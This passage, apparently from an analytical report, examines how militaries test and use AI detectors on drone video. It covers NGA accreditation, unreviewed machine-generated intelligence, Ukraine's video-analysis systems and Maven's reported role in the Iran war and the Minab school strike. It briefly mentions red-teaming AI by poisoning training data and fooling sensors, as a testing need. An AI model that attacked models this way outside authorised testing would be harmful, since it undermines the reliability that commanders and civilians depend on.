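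Reports from the field can fill some of the gaps if units are willing to share bad news. Steckler's squadron spent years trying to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Units found the pairing so unhelpful that some deployed without the drones. The Army nevertheless named the squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. An army that rewards such enthusiasm could collect hundreds of favourable reports about a detector without learning about its errors. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for troops to report failing systems.

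A Pentagon memorandum of May 2025 cut the staff of its independent testing office by nearly 74 per cent and the office's budget by 80 per cent, according to Steckler. Two former directors of testing warned that the cuts could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Steckler wants more testers, larger digital and live test ranges, and specialists who attack AI systems as an enemy would, by corrupting their training data and fooling their sensors.

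It is hard to say how much the cuts affect drone-video detectors. Most of the concern is about weapons and expensive autonomous platforms, and NGA has its own process for assessing models. Other agencies are adding testing capacity. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026) describes a new facility at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, where staff can try out models for work such as satellite tasking and data fusion. But an agency that tests models for its own use has some interest in passing them, and a commander who doubts a detector has fewer outsiders to ask than before May 2025.

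### What accreditation covers

NGA's accreditation scheme, launched as a pilot in 2024, is the closest thing to an official quality mark for a detector. DefenseScoop (2024) said the scheme aimed to create a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer-vision models are. In its own announcement, NGA (2024) stated the narrower aim of assessing how developers build and test their models.

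Assessing the method for building and testing models makes sense because a sound method should carry over from one version to the next. Maven's developers have revised its models as often as every 90 days, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. But assessing the method does not produce a value of *p*, so an officer still needs the developers' results for snow or infrared video before using the decision rule.

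Some of that information could go on the model card, a standard document in which developers describe a model's purpose, training data and test results. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that NGA had created its own standard card along with formal evaluation criteria. If the card breaks down results by terrain, season, height and sensor, a commander can look up the nearest match to the mission, but an average alone would be of little help. NGA does not appear to have published a completed card.

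The scheme started slowly. By May 2025, NGA had accredited two models, from Maven and another intelligence agency, and was only then inviting others to apply. When announcing them, Whitworth said that the agency had entered an "unchained phase" of AI adoption. Two models in nine months is a reasonable pace for a pilot, but accreditation would need to be much faster to keep up with the rapid adoption that his phrase suggests.

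### Intelligence that no person has reviewed

NGA already sends out some AI products without human review. Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that the agency now puts a standard border around each one with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) (Freedberg, 2025). Whitworth said that "no human hands" took part in preparing the label or sending out the product. He thought it important for combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this when reading one, and suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely.

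The agency apparently had no June 2026 deadline for Maven to start sending fully machine-generated intelligence, though some later accounts describe such a plan. The date seems to come from a misreading of Politico's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), which reported in September that Whitworth had announced "in June" that Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders. The article quoted the same remarks about human hands, so it meant June 2025, when the label was already in use.

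There is little public evidence of what has happened since. In *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, written testimony to a House subcommittee on 16 April 2026, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who now heads the agency, said that analysts use computer vision like Maven's to find objects automatically, so that they can "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence" (Bredenkamp, 2026). The testimony describes people working with detections and does not mention unreviewed products, but it does not show that the agency has stopped sending them out. There appear to be no published figures on how many unreviewed products there are or how often they are wrong. Geospatial intelligence also includes satellite images, so the label reveals little about drone video in particular.

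The pressure to rely on AI analysis will grow. Bredenkamp expects the amount of data reaching the agency to more than triple by the 2032 fiscal year. If the number of analysts and the amount each can review stay the same, the share that people examine will fall by more than two-thirds.

The label solves part of the problem by letting the reader decide whether to check the product. A planner who wants to know which roads are busy may accept it as it is, while an officer choosing a target can send it back to an analyst. But readers also need to know how often such products are right for that kind of object in those conditions. If the same warning appears on every product, good or bad, readers may soon barely notice it. The warning can also disappear when somebody copies the finding into another report.

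### Policy since January 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 pushes for wider use. In the passages Steckler quotes, it calls on the department to become an "AI-first" force, which "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows". For drone video, integrating AI into an existing workflow would mean adding boxes to an analyst's screen. Redesigning the work around AI could mean sending detections straight to the units that need them, which moves the software from the uses in the table where errors do less harm to the more dangerous ones. Hegseth's accompanying promise to remove barriers to speed, including testing, makes that move more likely to happen before anyone has measured the error rate.

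The main written limit, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls the wording deliberately loose and notes that an update was due by September 2026. Politico reports that a senior official can waive the directive's requirements. A detector that only labels video for an analyst is probably not a weapon system under this policy, even if a strike later depends on its label. For most of the uses in the table, then, the practical limits come from commanders' own procedures and the rules of engagement.

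The rules for approving a strike vary a great deal. According to Steckler, pilots described waiting five minutes for permission to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An hour gives an analyst time to rewind the video and ask for another view, so a detector that is too dangerous to use with a five-minute wait could be safe enough with an hour's wait.

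The Pentagon's AI office is starting with units that want the technology. Stanley (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, told a House subcommittee that the office was equipping the department's "most operationally demanding and forward-leaning" organisations, including special operations forces. Willing units make good first users, but their experience may not predict how more sceptical units will react. A defence official told Steckler that during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training.

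## Wartime use in Ukraine and Iran

War has made armed forces more willing to act with AI's help, but officials in both Ukraine and the United States still say that a person decides whether to attack. Software now affects what that person examines. Ukrainian operators increasingly watch the video feeds that software ranks as most important. In the Iran war, American officers approved strikes from long lists of targets that software had helped to sort, and some of those targets may not have been checked recently.

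### How Ukraine searches its drone video

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers to describe Ukraine's video analysis up to about the end of 2024. Drones, cameras, microphones and intercepted messages supply tens of terabytes of data a day to Delta, the defence ministry's system for showing enemy positions on a shared digital map. The Avengers team, which began as a volunteer group in 2022, builds the AI that searches images and video for Russian equipment.

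Avengers first trained its models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped driving past the cameras, and the models lost much of their value. The team turned to drone footage, where the camera's height, angle and resolution varied. It now favours several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, such as video from a particular drone. CSIS reports that these are much more accurate than a single large model.

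The team tests the models on a separate set of images that includes tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is a harder and more useful test than one on tanks in the open. CSIS says the training data is large enough for "high accuracy" but gives no percentage.

The models work with VEZHA, a system that streams live drone video to many operators at once. Software ranks the feeds by how much is happening in them, so a feed showing a column of vehicles ranks above one showing an empty field. Operators watch the same stream together, and what they record goes onto the map. People still do most of the classifying and recording, so a person normally confirms a finding before other units see it.

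No confirmation step will catch an important feed that the software ranks too low for operators to watch. Suppose 10 of 100 feeds show something important and operators can watch only 20. If they chose at random, they would expect to see two of the ten. If the software places eight of the ten in its top 20, they see four times as many. But nobody watches the other two, and one of them may show a tank hidden in a quiet field.

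After a flight, the software examines only the most difficult footage, such as blurred or high-altitude video, because the analysis takes so much computing power. People examine the clear video from low-flying drones. Ukraine therefore uses the software on footage that detectors usually do badly on, which makes sense if people are even worse at spotting a vehicle a few pixels long.

Most public accuracy figures are for tasks other than analyzing reconnaissance video. A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage, and that an operator orders each strike. CSIS is more optimistic and credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, although it also lists camouflaged targets among the technology's difficulties. Both describe software that guides attack drones, so neither gives the share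 of targets the Avengers models detect in reconnaissance video.

CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone attacks from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures measure whether a drone reaches its target despite jamming and unskilled piloting. They do not measure whether the target was correctly identified, since a drone can navigate accurately and still hit a decoy.

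Ukrainian forces rely on AI much more for other kinds of intelligence than for drone video. According to CSIS, AI replaces 99 per cent of human labour in analysing sound and text. A network of microphones called Zvook listens for drones and missiles, with a reported false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent. Many radar crews keep their sets off until Zvook raises an alert, and the radar then provides an independent check within moments. By contrast, an analyst who doubts that AI has correctly identified a truck in drone video may have to send another drone.

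Ukraine's long-term aim is for humans to make only the decisions to attack, chiefly because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. It was still far from that in 2024, when it began buying 10,000 drones with AI features. Its industry built about 2 million drones of all kinds that year.

### Combat footage as training data

The Avengers team relied on volunteers and private companies to label its footage, and wrote common rules for them covering matters such as resolution and season. Approved developers can train their own models on parts of the collection inside the ministry's protected system. A drone manufacturer can request footage shot from the same height and with the same type of camera as its own aircraft, which reduces domain shift without releasing the sensitive video.

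*'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, June 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train AI on 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, for uses including autonomous targeting and drone swarms.

People cannot label all of the footage. Even one box in one frame per minute would mean drawing 30 million boxes. Panev and colleagues reported that drawing a box by hand took 26 seconds, and at that rate the work would take one person about 108 years full-time. If software proposed the boxes and people needed only a second to accept or reject each one, it would take one person about four years, or a team of 50 about a month. Which frames are chosen therefore matters more than how many hours of footage there are, especially since many hours will show the same fields and parked vehicles.

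Mistakes in labeling combat footage also affect how models are trained and tested. If annotators miss a tank under a net, the model is trained to treat it as background. If they miss a tank in the test images and the model finds it, testers will count the detection as a false alarm. Footage of a strike can help, because a burning tank is easier to identify than a hidden one, but it shows only the targets that someone found and attacked.

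Even a detector trained on perfectly labeled video can struggle in places unlike those where the video was recorded. Half a million hours of video over Ukrainian fields should help a detector in eastern Europe, but would help less over Iranian desert or the Pacific, for the same reason that detectors trained in New Zealand struggled in Utah.

### Maven in the first days of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, says that during the planning the Maven Smart System suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites officials who said Maven also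 helped to choose the weapons.

Accounts differ on how much of this came from a language model. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic model that was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The number of targets suggested is similar to the number struck, but nothing published shows that they were the same targets.

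People had also listed many of the sites long before the attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. In many cases, Maven may therefore have been sorting and ranking old entries, which is a very different task from finding a target in an image.

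Little is publicly known about the role of drone video. The Washington Post report lists Maven's inputs as surveillance, logistics, sensor and intelligence data, which could include drone video. *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, an article on the minor website Developments Today, specifically lists drone feeds. Their use is plausible because Maven already combined detections from drones with other data, but this does not show that any target in Iran came from drone video. Video would be most useful against missile launchers and other mobile targets, and least necessary for a building that had been in a database for years.

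### The arithmetic of review

A day has 86,400 seconds, so one team that checked 1,000 targets in sequence would have about 86 seconds for each. In practice several teams can work at once, and they can finish some of the checks before the war starts. If *n* teams work around the clock on *N* targets, and they have already checked a share *f*, then

hours available per remaining target = 24*n* / (*N*(1 − *f*))

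The table gives the results for 1,000 targets.

| Teams working in parallel | Nothing checked beforehand | 90% checked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 12 hours |

The Pentagon has not published the number of teams or the share of targets checked in advance, so the true figure could lie anywhere in the table or outside it. The 86 seconds is a measure of pace and does not mean that anyone spent only 86 seconds on a target.

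The pace later slowed. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, an average of about 400 a day after the first day. One would expect this if they began with a prepared list and then had to find new targets. New targets need more checking during the war, so 400 of them could put reviewers under more pressure than 1,000 from a prepared list.

Preparing target lists in advance helps only if the checks are recent. The Israeli military has said that Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" on their lists. By 11 March the two countries had struck about 8,900 targets. If "thousands" meant 5,000 hours and the lists held only those targets, each one received an average of 34 minutes. Three people familiar with the US vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have had an updated check.

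Rechecking old entries would have taken fairly little time. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which 21 analysts could cover in one eight-hour shift. Ten minutes is enough to compare a new satellite picture with an old one, but not to watch a site on video and learn who uses it.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Early Iranian reports gave totals of up to 175, and a local prosecutor later announced 156 deaths. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which the United States has but Iran and Israel do not.

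The Pentagon had published no findings about the cause as of the latest reports in late October. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the event "correlated with a US strike", but would not say the United States was responsible. He also said the school was on an active base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* quotes him calling the investigation "complex" for that reason. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base since about 2015 and a play area was visible by 2017. President Trump has denied US responsibility and suggested that Iran fired the missile.

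A United Nations fact-finding mission said that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These findings do not settle what part software played in the strike.

Everything else about the cause comes from unnamed sources. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which reprints the story, also says that investigators had looked into whether AI models were to blame. The preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated DIA data. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for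 deadly Iran school strike* likewise blamed people who had missed changes in the satellite pictures.

The Los Angeles Times later found, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems were not connected. By mid-July, military leaders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

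In the autumn, Bloomberg reported that Maven had played a larger role. Its sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. That would be a form of automation bias. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

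The March and autumn accounts do not necessarily conflict. The outdated record existed before Maven used it, so AI need not have caused the original mistake, but Maven could have made it more dangerous by presenting an old entry as a current recommendation. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that the debate should address how AI amplifies existing failures, not only whether it misidentified a school. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how officers used the recommendation, which only the unpublished investigation could confirm.

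Some commentary goes well beyond the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relies on the Bloomberg report, in which AI was one of several causes, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI for anything at Minab.

None of these accounts establishes that drone video contributed to the strike or that a detector misread an image, so the case is poor evidence about the accuracy of AI video analysis. Video might even have prevented the attack, since an hour of clear footage on a school morning would probably have shown children arriving. But a drone might not have survived over a defended Iranian base, and someone would first have needed a reason to doubt the record.

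### Competing accounts of human review

Cooper said on 11 March that AI helped his command sift data in seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defence official told the Post that, under the usual procedure, officers nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab.

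Critics mostly accept that a person approved the strikes, but they question how much the approval achieved. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

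Both sides can be right, because an officer who sees a name, a set of coordinates and the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" can make a real decision about whether to attack it, but cannot tell from the screen that the label is ten years out of date. Lieutenant General Shanahan, Maven's first director, told the Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge".

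The human check also requires staff. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a programme in 2025 that had begun in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Zhang (2026) reported in July, in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Over an eight-hour shift, ten people dividing 1,000 targets equally would have nearly five minutes for each, while one person would have 29 seconds. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the Minab site.

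Senior officers had wanted to keep these specialists. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that when Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 about cutting the programme, all of them said he should leave it intact. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of it. Civilian leaders went against the commanders' advice when they removed some of the human checks, so the wartime decline in checking is not simply evidence that commanders had come to trust the software.

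### What wartime results can show

The Iran campaign shows that Maven can help a large force plan quickly and that commanders will use it in a major war. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a strike can succeed by every measure the military routinely takes and still hit the wrong place. At Minab, the missiles reached their coordinates, but the building they destroyed was a school. The Post reports that AI tools also help evaluate strikes afterwards. If such a tool relies on the same outdated label, it could record the school's destruction as a successful attack on a military facility.

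The number of errors that officials acknowledge is also a poor guide to the true error rate. Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had spent a weekend reviewing 39 reported incidents of harm to civilian sites, and that only the one at Minab matched a US strike. One mistake in 5,500 targets would be an error rate of 0.02 per cent. But even if 2 per cent of the targets, or 110, were wrong, the public might still know of only one mistake. Many of those strikes might have hit empty buildings or decoys and left no victims for anyone to report. Outsiders might, for example, have documented 22 of the 110, and the military might have accepted one of those.

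Some civilian deaths have causes other than misidentification. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in September 2026 a US bomb missed its target and hit a wedding. Investigators would need to sort deaths by cause before using them to judge a detector, and the records are getting worse. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

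Ukraine has better conditions for learning, since a drone often films the result of an attack and engineers can use the footage in training. But this footage shows results only for targets that somebody chose to strike.

A military could estimate its targeting error rate by drawing a random sample of the places it had struck and asking analysts who had not seen the original labels to identify each one from all the evidence now available. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, the error rate would very probably be below 1 per cent. This would take a small team some weeks. To learn about drone video in particular, the team would also need records showing which targets had depended on it.
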